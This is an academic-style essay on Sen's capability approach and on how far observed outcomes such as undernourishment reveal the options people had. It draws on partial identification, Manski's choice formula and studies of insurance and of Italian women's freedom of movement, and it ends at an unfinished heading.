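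The harshness is easiest to see over a lifetime. A woman of sixty may have few options because she left school at fifteen, when she had the same options as her classmates. An evaluator who looks at the options she had then will find nothing wrong with her situation now, while one who looks at her present options will find a great deal wrong. Anyone who relies on option sets has to say at what age she should stop bearing the consequences of her mistake, and the sets don't determine that age.

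Decancq and colleagues add an objection from the theory of equality of opportunity. One of its main principles is that people who make the same effort should do equally well. Suppose one man would get 10 if he made little effort and 20 if he made a lot, while another would get 14 and 16. If an evaluator values each set by its average, both sets are worth 15, and the two men seem to have equal opportunities. But if both work hard, one gets 20 and the other gets 16 for the same effort. Decancq and colleagues think the existing proposals for valuing sets all conflict with this principle.

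Those who stress personal responsibility reasonably worry about counting outcomes. If the religious man's thinness lowers his country's score, the government can raise the score by force-feeding him. An evaluator who pairs each outcome with its alternatives would at least notice the force-feeding, since it changes the man's refined functioning from eat little/*S* to one in which eating normally is the only option. She would record better nourishment and fewer options. Whether she judged the change an improvement overall would depend on how she weighed the two.

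People can weigh an outcome and the opportunities it was chosen from very differently. In *Characterizations of Consequentialism and Non-consequentialism*, Suzumura and Xu study people who can judge that choosing *x* from one set is better than choosing *y* from another. They contrast a consequentialist with a non-consequentialist, who take opposite attitudes to outcomes and opportunities. Two such people could have identical records of the force-fed man and still disagree about whether he was better off.

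Sen points out that if one life has more of some valuable thing than another, and no less of anything else, it is better however we weigh the different things. The neighbour with the full larder is better nourished than the poor woman and has every option she has, so he is better off. The force-fed prisoner is better nourished than the religious man but has fewer options, so this method doesn't rank them. Sen sees nothing embarrassing in leaving some pairs unranked.

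### What a person is actually able to do

According to Schokkaert, Sen answers the charge of harshness by proposing that capability sets should reflect "the actual ability to achieve". If someone's upbringing has left her unable to make a certain kind of decision well, the options that depend on such decisions should not count as fully hers. Her set is then smaller than it looked, and an evaluator who judges people by their capability sets will not blame her for failing to use options she never really had.

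An example from the philosopher Nicolas Côté shows why this is attractive. In *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), Weak-Willed Willy and Resolute Regina have the same four options every night for a week: completing job applications, solving logic problems, working on their essays or going out drinking with friends. If Willy can hardly ever resist a drink, it seems wrong to say that he is as free as Regina to finish his applications. Côté argues that existing measures of freedom treat an option as either perfectly accessible or perfectly inaccessible, and he proposes degrees of accessibility in between. Completing the applications could then count as an option that Willy has to a small degree.

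This answers much of Fleurbaey's objection, but it can't answer all of it. If failing to take a better option always meant that the person was unable to take it, each person's set would contain only what she did. The religious man would count as unable to eat, and we could no longer distinguish him from the poor woman. So some people must have been able to do better than they did. For them, judging the outcome and judging the set still give different results, and an evaluator still has to decide whether a bad outcome matters when the person could have avoided it.

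Sen does not seem to disagree that it can. In a reply to another article by Fleurbaey, he argued that theories of justice have to compare people's achievements as well as their freedoms.

In some cases, the outcome alone is as useful as the outcome together with its alternatives. Robeyns notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* that people who use the approach to assess individuals often look only at functionings, or at functionings and capabilities together. She accepts looking at functionings alone for people who cannot choose for themselves, such as infants.

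### What an observer can find out

Schokkaert argues that refined functionings are easier to observe than capability sets, which is a practical reason to prefer them. We can see what people achieve and often find signs of whether they had a choice, but we cannot directly observe the options they did not take.

This can't be right as a claim about *x*/*S*. The pair contains the set *S*, so an observer who doesn't know *S* doesn't know *x*/*S* either. If there are ten things a person might have been able to do, and we know only which one she did, her menu could be any of 512.

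It may not even be clear which options a person has. Schokkaert describes a problem that Basu raised about people whose options depend on one another. For example, one man has eight loaves and two litres of milk, and another has two loaves and eight litres. They trade at one loaf per litre until each has five of both. At that price, the first man could apparently have gone on trading until he had two loaves and eight litres. But there are only ten litres in total and the second man wants to keep five, so the first can't have more than five unless the second changes his mind. Whether the first man had the option of eight litres depends on whether we treat the second man's choice as fixed.

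Schokkaert suggests that refined functionings may cope better with this problem, because they don't require a full description of everything each person could have done. The complete refined functioning *x*/*S* does require one, but an observer often needs less. To tell fasting from starving, she needs to know only whether the menu includes eating normally. Half of the 512 possible menus do, and she can ignore all the other differences among them. Bread in the cupboard or money in a purse may settle the question. For the two mothers, she has to find out how much bread there was, because she needs to know whether there was enough for both parent and child.

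Fleurbaey would extend this method to other freedoms. He would judge whether people are free from avoidable disease by looking at their health together with their access to medical care and the conditions that public health policy affects. He would also look at people's education, income and social relations to judge whether their formal freedoms are real. Schokkaert admits that such indirect indicators require careful study of how each one relates to a person's choices.

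But someone who prefers to evaluate capability sets can also check whether there is food in the cupboard. The practical advantage comes from asking about only some of a person's alternatives instead of all of them, and we can do that whether or not we include those alternatives in the description of the outcome. The evidence can also mislead us in either case. For example, we might see a full fridge and wrongly conclude that its owner, who has anorexia, is able to eat.

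## What an observed outcome proves about the options behind it

A food survey can record what people ate, but not what they could have eaten instead. Economists have the same problem when they know what a shopper bought but not what was on the shelf, and they have worked out fairly precisely what they can infer in such cases.

A larger survey helps when there is too little data, but not when the data are of the wrong kind. If a survey of 1,000 people finds 200 of them undernourished, the national rate is probably within about 2.5 percentage points of 20%, and surveying 100,000 people would cut that margin to a quarter of a point. But if the survey records only how well nourished people are, even interviewing the whole country would not show which of the hungry had food at home.

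A quantity is identified if someone could work it out from an unlimited supply of a given kind of data. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) therefore asks what a researcher could learn if she knew the whole distribution her data came from, and treats the problem of limited samples separately. Often the researcher could only narrow the quantity to a range of values, in which case economists call it partially identified.

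### One person and one choice

Suppose there are four things a person might conceivably do, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and we see her do *b*. Her set of options must contain *b*, since nobody does what she can't do. The observation proves nothing more than this. Take any set that contains *b*, however large or small. A person who liked *b* best would choose it from that set, so seeing *b* can't rule the set out. Each of the other three options may be present or absent, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities:

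{*b*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*}, {*b*, *c*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}

There were fifteen possible non-empty sets before the observation, so it has eliminated seven. Watching her do *b* every day for a year eliminates no more. If she does *c* one day, then *c* was in her set that day, but we can infer that it was in her set on the other days only if we assume her options stayed the same.

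An observer who does not know what options a person had also cannot infer the person's preferences from the choice. A man who eats porridge every morning may love porridge, or there may be nothing else in the house. In *Revealed Attentional Interference*, Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) restate the general form of a well-known result, that any pattern of choices is compatible with any ranking of the options if we may suppose that the person considered only the option chosen. Because the observer sees only the choice, she has to know something about preferences before she can learn more about options.

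### Adding what the person wants

Suppose the observer knows that the woman prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *d*, and that she always takes the best option available. The observer sees her take *b*. Option *a* must have been unavailable, or she would have taken it. But *c* and *d* may or may not have been available, because she would have passed them over anyway. Her set of options could therefore have been {*b*}, {*b*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*} or {*b*, *c*, *d*}.

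How much her choice tells us depends on where it comes in her ranking:

| What she does | Sets that contain it | Sets left once we know her ranking |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, her favourite | 8 | 8 |
| *b* | 8 | 4 |
| *c* | 8 | 2 |
| *d*, the one she likes least | 8 | 1 |

If she ends up with *d*, her last choice, we know it was her only option. If she gets her favourite, knowing her ranking doesn't help, because she may have had every option or only that one. So we can infer from her behaviour and preferences that an option she wanted more was missing, but never that an option she would have rejected was available. We see only what she does, and adding or removing an option she would have rejected doesn't change that.

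This result suits elementary evaluation, which values a set of options only by its best member. On that view, an observer who knows what the woman chose and how she values it also knows what her whole set is worth. The observer can't find out whether she also had options she ranks lower, but under elementary evaluation those options don't matter. Anyone who thinks unused options do matter needs to know which ones she had, and her choice doesn't reveal that.

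The result also explains why one of Sen's two people is easier to classify than the other. If we know that the poor woman wants to eat and would have taken food if she could, her hunger shows that she had none. The religious man prefers to fast, so his hunger doesn't show whether his larder is full or empty. The devout man whose larder was emptied by thieves fasts both before and after the theft.

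The inference about the poor woman is only as reliable as our knowledge of what she wants. People sometimes stop wanting what they believe they can't have, and philosophers call the resulting preference adaptive. If years of scarcity have led her to want only one meal a day, then one meal a day is her favourite option, and her case belongs in the top row of the table. Her deprivation gets harder to detect in her behaviour as she becomes reconciled to it.

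To infer a person's options from what she achieved, we must also be right about how she chooses. A mother who gives her share of food to her child would rather eat than go hungry, other things being equal. An observer who knew only this and saw her go hungry would wrongly conclude that there was no food in the house, because her preference for eating doesn't take her child's hunger into account.

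#### Car insurance

Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, found the same one-sided result in real data on 111,890 American households that had bought collision insurance for a car. Each household had chosen one of five deductibles (the part of a claim it pays itself), from $100 to $1,000. The researchers knew the price of every deductible for every household, but not which deductibles each household had chosen among. An agent may have quoted only some of them, or a household short of cash may have ruled out the highest.

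Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that households differ in how much they dislike risk, that they choose sensibly given that dislike, and that each chose among at least three of the five deductibles. On those assumptions, more than three households in four must have been choosing from fewer than five, because some of their choices make no sense otherwise. But the lower limit on the share that had all five is zero, so even data on more than a hundred thousand households can't show that any of them had the full list.

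#### When her ranking depends on the menu

All this assumes that a person ranks the options in the same order whatever else is available. Sen's newspaper reader doesn't, because he reads nothing when *The Times* is the only paper the government allows. An observer who saw him reading nothing, and knew that he prefers *The Times* to reading nothing, would wrongly infer that *The Times* was unavailable. If a person's ranking may change in any way with the available options, all eight sets are possible again.

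An observer may be able to infer a rejected option, however, if she knows how a person's ranking changes with the options available. Suppose she knows that the road out of the devout man's district is open, and that he stays and eats little as long as he could eat normally there, but leaves if he couldn't. If she sees him stay and eat little, she can infer that normal meals were available. This is an exception to the rule that outcomes don't reveal rejected options, and it depends on very detailed knowledge of one man's reasons.

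### Why good outcomes prove more than bad ones

If someone is well nourished, they must have been able to be, but if someone is undernourished, they may or may not have been able to avoid it. This is because whatever happens must have been possible, while many possible things don't happen. A record of what people achieved therefore gives a minimum for what they could have achieved, but not a maximum.

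The minimum covers only the combination of things that the person achieved. If a mother eats on Monday while her child goes without, and the child eats on Tuesday while she goes without, the record proves that each of them could be fed, but not that both could be fed on the same day.

Neither hunger nor good nourishment shows that a person could have done otherwise. A person with a full larder and a prisoner whom guards force-feed are both well nourished, but only the first could have chosen not to eat. If freedom means having an alternative, good nourishment is no better evidence of freedom than hunger is.

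### A whole population

It might seem that these problems would average out over a large population, but they don't. Let *L* be the share of people who cannot eat properly, and let *p* be the share of the rest who fast. Everyone in the first group is undernourished, and so is a fraction *p* of everyone else, so the rate of undernourishment that a survey finds is

*r* = *L* + (1 − *L*)*p*

The survey measures *r*. That leaves one equation with two unknowns. If *r* is 20%, *L* can't be more than 20%, because *p* can't be negative, but it can be anything from 0 to 20%:

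| Cannot eat (*L*) | Fast, among those who can eat (*p*) | Undernourished (*r*) | Share of the undernourished who could have eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 20% | 50% |
| 15% | 5.9% | 20% | 25% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Every row fits the survey perfectly, and a larger survey would estimate the 20% more precisely without favouring any row. Choosing between the rows therefore requires an assumption about *p* that the survey does not support. Most people would sensibly assume that the truth lies near the bottom of the table, since few populations contain many people who fast until they are undernourished.

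Changes over time are no easier to interpret. If *r* falls from 20% to 15% between two surveys, this does not show that fewer people are being deprived of food, though a government might claim it does. *r* would fall by the same amount if *L* tripled from 5% to 15% and everyone who had been fasting stopped.

The equation also relies on the slightly generous assumption that everyone who eats could have fasted. If some of them could not, like the force-fed prisoner, the share of people who had a real choice between eating and fasting could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

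#### Manski's formula

The equation is the simplest case of a formula that the economist Charles Manski gave in 1977 for people whose menus the researcher can't see. Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, was writing about models of choice in general, and Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, restate his formula. In slightly simpler notation, the probability that someone chooses option *j* is

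Pr(*j*) = the sum, over every menu *C* that contains *j*, of Pr(*j* given *C*) × Pr(*C*)

Pr(*C*), the probability that a person faces menu *C*, describes opportunity, and Pr(*j* given *C*), the probability that she picks *j* from that menu, describes preference. We observe only the total. In the food survey there are two menus. People who can only eat little make up a share *L* of the population and eat little with probability 1, while those who can also eat normally make up 1 − *L* and eat little with probability *p*. The formula then gives the total share who eat little as *L* + (1 − *L*)*p*.

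The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options can form 1,023 menus, and each menu has its own probability and pattern of choice. Dagsvik (2012), in *Making Sen's capability approach operational*, proposes treating a person's capability set as her menu in this type of model, which would bring Sen's question and Manski's together. He also observes that empirical studies of capability have typically analysed what people achieved, without modelling their preferences and capability sets separately.

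#### Assuming that everyone had every option

Researchers who can't see people's menus often assume that everyone had the same full menu. In the food survey, this means setting *L* at zero and concluding that a fifth of the population prefers to go hungry.

Crawford and colleagues used a simulation to measure the error that can come from wrongly assuming that people could choose any of the options. They simulated 1,000 consumers who each made ten choices among up to five products, and set the weight the consumers gave to one product characteristic at 2. They then estimated that weight from the choices, assuming that all five products were always available. When this was true, the estimate was almost exactly 2. When half of the consumers were choosing from only four products, it averaged about 1.28. When 30% of the consumers had only two products to choose from, it averaged 0.86.

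The error makes consumers seem to care less about a product's merits than they do, because a consumer who couldn't buy the product that suited her best appears to have turned it down. The size of the error depends a lot on which option is missing. Removing the favourite from the options of 10% of consumers, when it was much better than the next best, lowered the estimate to 1.26, about as much as removing a random product from the options of half of them. A prosperous observer who decides that people with few options have simple tastes is presumably making a similar error.

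### Watching choices change when the menu changes

An observer can learn more if she sees the same person choose from several menus and knows what was on each. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, consider a person whose menus are known to the observer but who may not notice everything on them. Like the hungry woman who hasn't heard of the relief kitchen, this person may overlook an option she would have liked. Their one assumption about what she notices is that removing an option she overlooks doesn't change which others she notices.

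This is enough to infer a preference from a reversal. Suppose she picks *x* when *y* is available, but picks something else when *y* is removed and *x* remains. If she had overlooked *y*, removing it would not have changed her choice. So she had noticed *y* and still picked *x*, which means she prefers *x* to *y*.

In one of their examples, a customer visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which has room for two products. Masatlioglu and colleagues use letters for the products, but groceries are easier to follow. The customer likes dates best, then oats, then rice, then lentils. The shop puts lentils and rice in the first aisle whenever it has them. Oats come in boxes too large to share an aisle with lentils, and dates fill any space left over. The observer knows what is in stock but not what the customer likes or where she looks. She sees this:

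| In stock | What the customer buys |
|---|---|
| Lentils, rice, oats, dates | Rice |
| Rice, oats, dates | Oats |
| Oats, dates | Dates |
| Lentils, oats | Lentils |

The customer prefers oats to lentils, even though she never buys oats when lentils are in stock and buys lentils when only those two are in stock. When the lentils ran out, she switched from rice to oats, so she had noticed the lentils and prefers rice to them. When the rice ran out, she switched from oats to dates, so she had noticed the rice and prefers oats to it. Since she prefers oats to rice and rice to lentils, she prefers oats to lentils.

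The same reasoning can show that a person knew about an option he rejected, which no single observation could do. The devout man left his district once he could no longer eat normally. By the argument of Masatlioglu and colleagues, he had therefore noticed that he could eat normally and preferred not to, and both conclusions are correct. But their model assumes that his ranking is fixed, so it allows only two explanations for his leaving: he hadn't noticed at first that he could leave, or he later failed to notice that he could stay. In fact, he left because staying would have been a different act once he had no food to refuse. We can't tell from his choices alone whether the menu changed what he noticed or what he wanted.

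The method has two further limits. If the person's choices never reverse, she may have noticed everything on every menu, or only the option she took each time, and Masatlioglu and colleagues say there is then no way of knowing which. The method also requires an observer who knows what was on each menu. An observer in a supermarket can look at the stock list, but someone studying hunger usually has no equivalent and is trying to find out what was available.

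### What "could have eaten" means

The share of people who cannot eat, *L*, also depends on what we mean by "cannot". Schokkaert points out that options people don't take are counterfactual, meaning they concern what would have happened if something had been different. Whether someone could have eaten can therefore depend on what we suppose was different.

The popular reading of "she could have eaten" as "she would have eaten if she had tried" works for many cases, but it fails when someone is unable to try. It correctly implies that the religious man could have eaten and that the poor woman could not. Now suppose a woman has fainted at a table with bread on it. If she had tried to eat, she would have been conscious and would have succeeded. Yet she plainly could not have eaten while she lay there, because she was unable to try.

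Fainting is an extreme case, and others are less clear-cut. A man with severe depression may lie in bed for days with food in the kitchen. His legs work and the cupboard isn't locked, so he would succeed if he tried to get up and eat, but his illness prevents him from trying. On the conditional reading, he could have eaten, and many doctors would object to that.

We could repair the reading by requiring both that a person is able to try and that she would succeed if she tried. But this uses the idea of ability to explain what ability is. Applying the original test again, by asking whether the depressed man would try if he tried to try, leaves us with the same problem.

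The meaning given to "could" can change the figures considerably. In a hypothetical village of a hundred adults, twenty are undernourished. Eight have no food within reach. Five could eat at a relief kitchen but don't know that it exists. Three have food at home but are prevented by illness from trying to eat it. Four are fasting. If "could" requires only that some series of steps would have led to food, then *L* is 8%. If a person must also know the steps, so that trying would have worked, *L* is 13%. If she must be able to try as well, *L* is 16%. These figures assume complete knowledge of every villager, so they would still differ even if the identification problem were solved.

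The right reading probably depends on the purpose. An agency deciding how much food to deliver needs the figure of 8, because the other twelve people have food within reach. An agency that wants to know how many people it could help in any way needs the figure of 16, and would give the extra eight directions or medical care.

An observer also cannot settle the question by putting a meal in front of an undernourished man and seeing whether he eats it. If he does, she learns that he can eat when someone brings him a meal. But bringing the meal changed his options, so she still does not know what he could have eaten the day before, when nobody came.

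### Ten rations and a hundred people

Each of these readings is about one person at a time, so each is subject to the problem Basu raised about people whose options depend on one another.

Suppose a hundred hungry people want food and a relief truck brings ten rations. The first ten to arrive take one each. Any one of the other ninety could have set out earlier and been among the first ten. If she had, and everyone else had acted as they did, she would have got a ration and someone else would have gone without. The ten who ate obviously could have eaten. So each of the hundred could have eaten, although no outcome would have fed more than ten.

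Putting these answers into the equation for the population gives an absurd result. Nobody was unable to eat, so *L* is zero. Ninety people are undernourished, so *r* is 90% and *p* must be 90% too. But *p* is meant to be the share of people who fast, and nobody in the queue is fasting. The equation works only if one person's options don't depend on what the others do.

On a stricter reading, a person can eat only if she would get food whatever the others did. The number of people who could have eaten then falls from a hundred to zero, since any ten others might have reached the truck first. This is also hard to accept, because ten people did eat.

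Economists can often ignore the problem when they study a single buyer in a large market. One more person buying rice hardly affects the price, so we can say that she could have bought some whatever her neighbours did. Schokkaert notes that a large market differs in this way from a trade between two people, like the one over loaves and milk. But the problem returns, even in a large market, when we ask what many people could have bought at once. Any one labourer with a little money might be able to buy rice in a famine, but if all of them tried, the price would rise above what they could pay.

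A second village also has a hundred people, and ten of them eat, but its truck has brought a hundred rations. The other ninety are fasting. The two villages have the same outcomes and, if we hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, the same individual menus, because in both villages each person could have eaten. Even Sen's refined functionings are the same, since ninety people in each village ate little when they could have eaten normally. To tell the villages apart, an observer has to know which groups of people could all have eaten.

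## Assumptions that allow options to be estimated from behaviour

A researcher cannot use a survey of nourishment alone to separate the share of people who cannot eat (*L*) from the share of the others who fast (*p*). To estimate *L*, the researcher has to add something the survey does not contain, and the simplest addition is an assumption about what everybody wants.

### Everyone would take the option

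Sen relies on a claim of this kind when he treats life expectancy as a guide to freedom. He says the option of living longer is "typically grabbed", so when people die young we can usually infer that they had no chance of a longer life. The same reasoning applied to food sets *p* at zero, so *L* equals the share of people who are undernourished.

The claim can be slightly false and still be useful. If at most 2% of those who can eat are fasting, and a survey finds that 20% of people are undernourished, then *L* is between 18.4% and 20%. The same assumption gives a proportionally less precise estimate where hunger is rare. If only 3% are undernourished, *L* could be anything from 1% to 3%, and up to two thirds of the undernourished might be fasting.

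Sen's own example, life expectancy, is a fairly safe guide to the options people had. If one person in a hundred turned down twenty years of life that she could have had, average life expectancy would fall by 0.2 years, far less than the 16-year gap between South Africa and Sri Lanka in the figures he used.

Some poverty indices rely on similar reasoning. In *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*, Alkire (2015) presents Sen's approach as a framework for measuring well-being that can guide policy. She and the economist James Foster devised the counting method behind the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which covers ten deprivations, including undernourishment, missed schooling, dirty cooking fuel and a lack of electricity. The index records outcomes and possessions, but most people would avoid these deprivations if they could, so it is reasonable to treat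 them as signs of missing options. The lack of a car or a university degree would be much harder to interpret this way.

The counting method also partly protects against mistaking choice for poverty. Undernourishment carries a sixth of the total weight, and a household counts as poor only if its deprivations add up to at least a third. So if a man fasts in a comfortable house, his household does not count as poor. But if his family also cooks on wood, refuses electricity and owns almost nothing, all for religious reasons, each of these adds an eighteenth. The total is then a third, so the household counts as poor.

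People sometimes refuse even a longer life. A Jehovah's Witness may turn down a blood transfusion, and a patient with advanced cancer may prefer three months at home to six in hospital. They are refusing a combination, such as a longer life spent in hospital. Nearly everyone would accept extra years if they had to give up nothing for them, but many of the extra years open to people require giving something up. A smoker who would live longer without cigarettes has an option he doesn't take, and it would be odd to conclude from his early death that he never had it.

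If we assume that everyone who can eat does eat, we must conclude that both of Sen's people are starving, which is true of the poor woman but not of the religious man.

### Similar people have similar options

Researchers can estimate people's options without making claims about what they want by assuming that people in similar circumstances have similar options. If two families have the same income, number of children and nearby shops, and one of them eats well, the other probably could too.

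Gotoh and Kobayashi (2020), in *On Measurement and Evaluation of Health Care Services*, applied this idea to nursing care. They used patients' own assessments of how far the service had helped them achieve two functionings, which they called the art of living and the use of social services. They then grouped patients with a similar ability to use the service and estimated each group's frontier, the outer edge of what its members could achieve. Suppose Aiko scores 8 and 3 on the two functionings, Emi scores 5 and 6, and Yuki scores 4 and 4. If they belong to the same group, Yuki could apparently have had Emi's result, which is better than her own on both functionings.

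Sen attributed differences in survival to differences in options. A researcher who assumes that everyone in a group has the same options must instead attribute differences within the group to what people want or how they use what they have. If their options differ in a way she has not recorded, that difference will look like a difference in taste.

For example, the woman who could choose among three lives had the same income and the same shops as her disabled neighbour. In a survey with no question about disability, they belong to the same group. If the first woman travels to work, her neighbour appears to be staying at home by choice.

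The error can grow with the size of the group. Suppose each family has a one in ten chance of eating well through luck, such as having a relative abroad who sends money. The chance that at least one family eats well is 41% in a group of five and 99.5% in a group of fifty. If a researcher takes one well-fed family as proof that the whole group could have eaten, she will almost never find anyone who lacked food in groups of fifty. She could require a quarter of the group to eat well before drawing that conclusion, but she would have to choose the threshold herself.

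Smaller and better-matched groups reduce the risk of hidden differences between families. But if a researcher matches families on everything that affects what they eat, including their tastes, every family in a group will eat the same, and comparing them will show only that each family can eat what it already eats.

If the survey records wealth, comparing people of similar wealth classifies Sen's two people correctly, since the religious man's prosperous neighbours eat and the poor woman's neighbours go hungry too. But the same comparison would wrongly count a wife in a prosperous household whose husband locks up the food as fasting, because other women in such households eat well.

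### Restricted women in Italy

Researchers can also estimate wants and options together. Andreassen and Di Tommaso (2018), in *Estimating capabilities with random scale models*, did this for Italian women's freedom of movement, using a 2006 telephone survey on violence against women. They kept the 17,350 women aged 26 to 65 who had a partner and were able to work. The survey covered eight activities outside the home: meeting friends, going out in the evening, shopping, driving, playing sport, going to the cinema or theatre, volunteering or attending a club, and any other outings. Of these women, 26.2% did at most two activities, 19.7% did three, and 54.1% did four or more.

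Andreassen and Di Tommaso assumed that a woman who can do many activities can also do few, so only three capability sets are possible: the lowest level of activity, the lower two levels, or all three. This assumption alone implies that at most 45.9% of the women were restricted, because the 54.1% who did four or more activities must have had all three levels open to them. It gives no lower limit, since every woman who did less may have preferred to. Any more precise figure depends on the rest of the model.

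The rest of the model is a version of Manski's formula. Each woman gives every level of activity a score, made up of a part that depends on her recorded characteristics and a random part that stands for everything else. She picks the highest-scoring level that is open to her. If *v*ⱼ is the recorded part of her score for level *j*, and the random parts follow a standard distribution, the probability that she picks *j* from a capability set *C* is

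*P*ⱼ(*C*) = exp(*v*ⱼ) / the sum of exp(*v*ₖ) over every level *k* in *C*

A second formula of the same form gives the probability *r*(*C*) that a woman's capability set is *C*. To do four or more activities, she must have the full set, *C*₃, and want to use it, so the probability of seeing her do so is *P*₃(*C*₃) × *r*(*C*₃).

The two formulas use different characteristics. Andreassen and Di Tommaso assumed that a woman's age and education affect only what she wants. They assumed that her health, whether she works, the region she lives in, her partner's schooling, the age gap between them and any violence by him affect only what she can do.

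An estimated 24.9% of the women were restricted, with 12.7% confined to the lowest level and 12.2% to the lower two. In a simulation that removed all the restrictions, the share doing four or more activities rose by 16.6 percentage points, but some of the restricted women did the same as before because they preferred to do little.

#### Which characteristics count as restrictions

A woman in poor health who seldom goes out may be unable to, or she may not want to. Andreassen and Di Tommaso therefore ran the model again, letting health and work influence what women want. The total share restricted hardly changed, falling to 23.4%. But the share confined to the lowest level fell from 12.7% to 3.8%, or from 2,201 women to 662, although the women and their behaviour were the same. The original version fitted the data slightly better, but Andreassen and Di Tommaso say that choosing between the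 two requires information or assumptions from outside the data.

Education raises the same problem, but Andreassen and Di Tommaso left it among the influences on preferences. In the original version of their model, a degree raises a woman's chance of doing four or more activities by about 29 percentage points, compared with not finishing high school. The model attributes all of this difference to what women want. However, the survey did not record income, and Andreassen and Di Tommaso accept that education may partly stand in for it, since going out costs money. If so, the model treats some women who could not afford to go out as preferring to stay in. The survey also lacked information on children, who can keep a parent at home even when she would like to go out.

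#### What the formula contributes

In a simpler version with only two levels, quiet and active, the share of women who are active is the share who are free to be active multiplied by the share who would choose it if free. If 60% of women are active, 80% may be free and 75% of those want to be active, or 75% may be free and 80% of those want to be active.

It seems that comparing different groups of women should settle the matter. Suppose that age affects only what women want and region affects only what they can do, and that a survey finds these shares of active women:

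| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| North | 72% | 54% |
| South | 48% | 36% |

All four figures fit if 90% of northern women and 60% of southern women are free, and if 80% of younger women and 60% of older women want to be active. They fit just as well if 75% and 50% are free, and 96% and 72% want to be active. The comparison shows that a southern woman is a third less likely to be free than a northern one. But the share of northern women who are restricted could be anything from 0 to 28%.

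*Estimating capabilities with random scale models* counts, in its appendix, four equations and four unknowns in a case like this and suggests that the model may be identified, though it warns that counting equations is not generally reliable in this setting. The count is misleading in this case because any three of the four figures determine the fourth.

In Andreassen and Di Tommaso's full model, the missing information comes from the shape of the curve that links characteristics to probabilities. In another invented case, every woman faces the same chance of being restricted, and 60% of women are active at age 30, 45% at age 45 and 30% at age 60. Their formula requires the odds of wanting to be active to change by the same factor every fifteen years. This is possible only if 90% of women are free and 10% are restricted, which makes the odds 2 to 1 at 30, even at 45 and 1 to 2 at 60.

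Suppose instead that the share of women who want to be active falls by the same number of percentage points every fifteen years. The same survey results then fit any free share from 60% to 100%, so between 0 and 40% of women may be restricted. The precise figure of 10% therefore came entirely from the choice of curve. With many characteristics in the model, a badly wrong curve should eventually fit poorly, but quite different curves may fit about equally well.

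Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that restricted women are as keen to go out as free women with the same recorded characteristics. This is doubtful for a woman who has lived for years with a controlling husband and no longer thinks about going out. Molinari observes that things researchers cannot see, such as a shortage of cash, may affect both what people want and what options they have. She considers allowing for this especially relevant but difficult.

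#### Probabilities for individuals

Andreassen and Di Tommaso's model estimates the probability that a woman is restricted, but they do not claim to know which women are. The probability ranges from 6.6% to 53.7% across the kinds of women they compare, and is highest for a southern woman who is in poor health, does not work and has a psychologically abusive, less educated and much older partner. They imagine two women, Mary and Julie, who both stay at home. Given their characteristics, Mary is unlikely to have the full capability set and Julie is likely to have it, so Julie has more expected freedom even though they do the same thing.

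A similar model could tell Sen's two people apart if it included characteristics such as wealth and religion. Suppose that 1% of well-off people and 40% of poor people cannot eat, and that among members of a certain religion who can eat, 5% fast until they are undernourished. An undernourished member of this religion then has a 17% chance of being unable to eat if he is well off, and a 93% chance if he is poor.

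But suppose the survey does not ask about religion, and only one person in a thousand in the whole population fasts. The estimated chance that the well-off man is unable to eat then rises to 91%. Hardly anyone as rich as he is goes short of food, but fasting is rarer still, so being unable to eat looks like the more likely explanation of his hunger.

### Prices that change what people notice

Researchers often try to separate wants from options by finding something that affects only one of them. A religious festival may change how many people want to eat without changing how much food they have, and a flood that washes out a road may do the opposite. Such cases are hard to find. For instance, economists studying shopping have made the questionable assumption that advertising tells people which products exist without making them like the products more.

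In *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) allow the same price to affect both whether people compare their options and which one they choose. Suppose that people on one insurance plan could switch to a rival. If everyone compares the two plans, only the difference in price matters, so raising the current plan's price by $10 should drive as many people to the rival as raising the rival's price by $10 would drive back. But if many people stay on their plan without comparing, they won't notice the rival's price, whereas a rise in their own premium may prompt them to look. People will then respond more to the current plan's price than to the rival's, and the size of this asymmetry shows how many people the rise has prompted to compare plans.

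Let *μ* be the share of people who compare the plans, let *s* be the rival's share of customers, and suppose that the current plan's price affects *μ* but the rival's price does not. For small changes in price,

proportional change in *μ* = (customers the rival gains when the current plan's price rises − customers the current plan gains when the rival's price rises by the same amount) / *s*

with the customers measured as shares of the whole market. If the rival has 10% of the market, and the two gains are 1.5 and 1 percentage points, the extra half a point divided by 10% gives 5%. So the price rise increased the number of people comparing plans by a twentieth, perhaps from 20% to 21%. To get from changes in *μ* to its level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl add a further assumption, that everyone would compare plans if the current one became expensive enough.

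Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a related version of the method on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices. Each choice was from a random selection of the same ten goods from the university bookstore, and expensive goods were more likely to appear. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then estimated the students' preferences without using the record of which goods had been shown. A standard model, which assumes that all ten goods were always available, gave price a weight of −0.05. Their own method gave −0.20 or −0.16, depending on how they fitted it, close to the −0.17 they found when they did use the record. They also nearly recovered the rule that determined which goods appeared.

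Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied the method to 79,286 older Americans choosing insurance for prescription drugs. These people had 11.9 plans to choose from on average, and 93.7% kept the one they already had. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimated that only 15% looked beyond their current plan, so the average number of plans considered was only about two. When they assumed that everyone had looked, they could explain why so many people stayed only if getting used to a new plan cost $1,224. Allowing for inattention reduced this estimate to $287.

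All the insurance plans were available, so this part of the study measures how many people are like the hungry woman who hasn't heard about the relief kitchen. In the bookstore experiment, the missing goods were unavailable. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell whether people overlooked an option or lacked it.

### A range instead of a single answer

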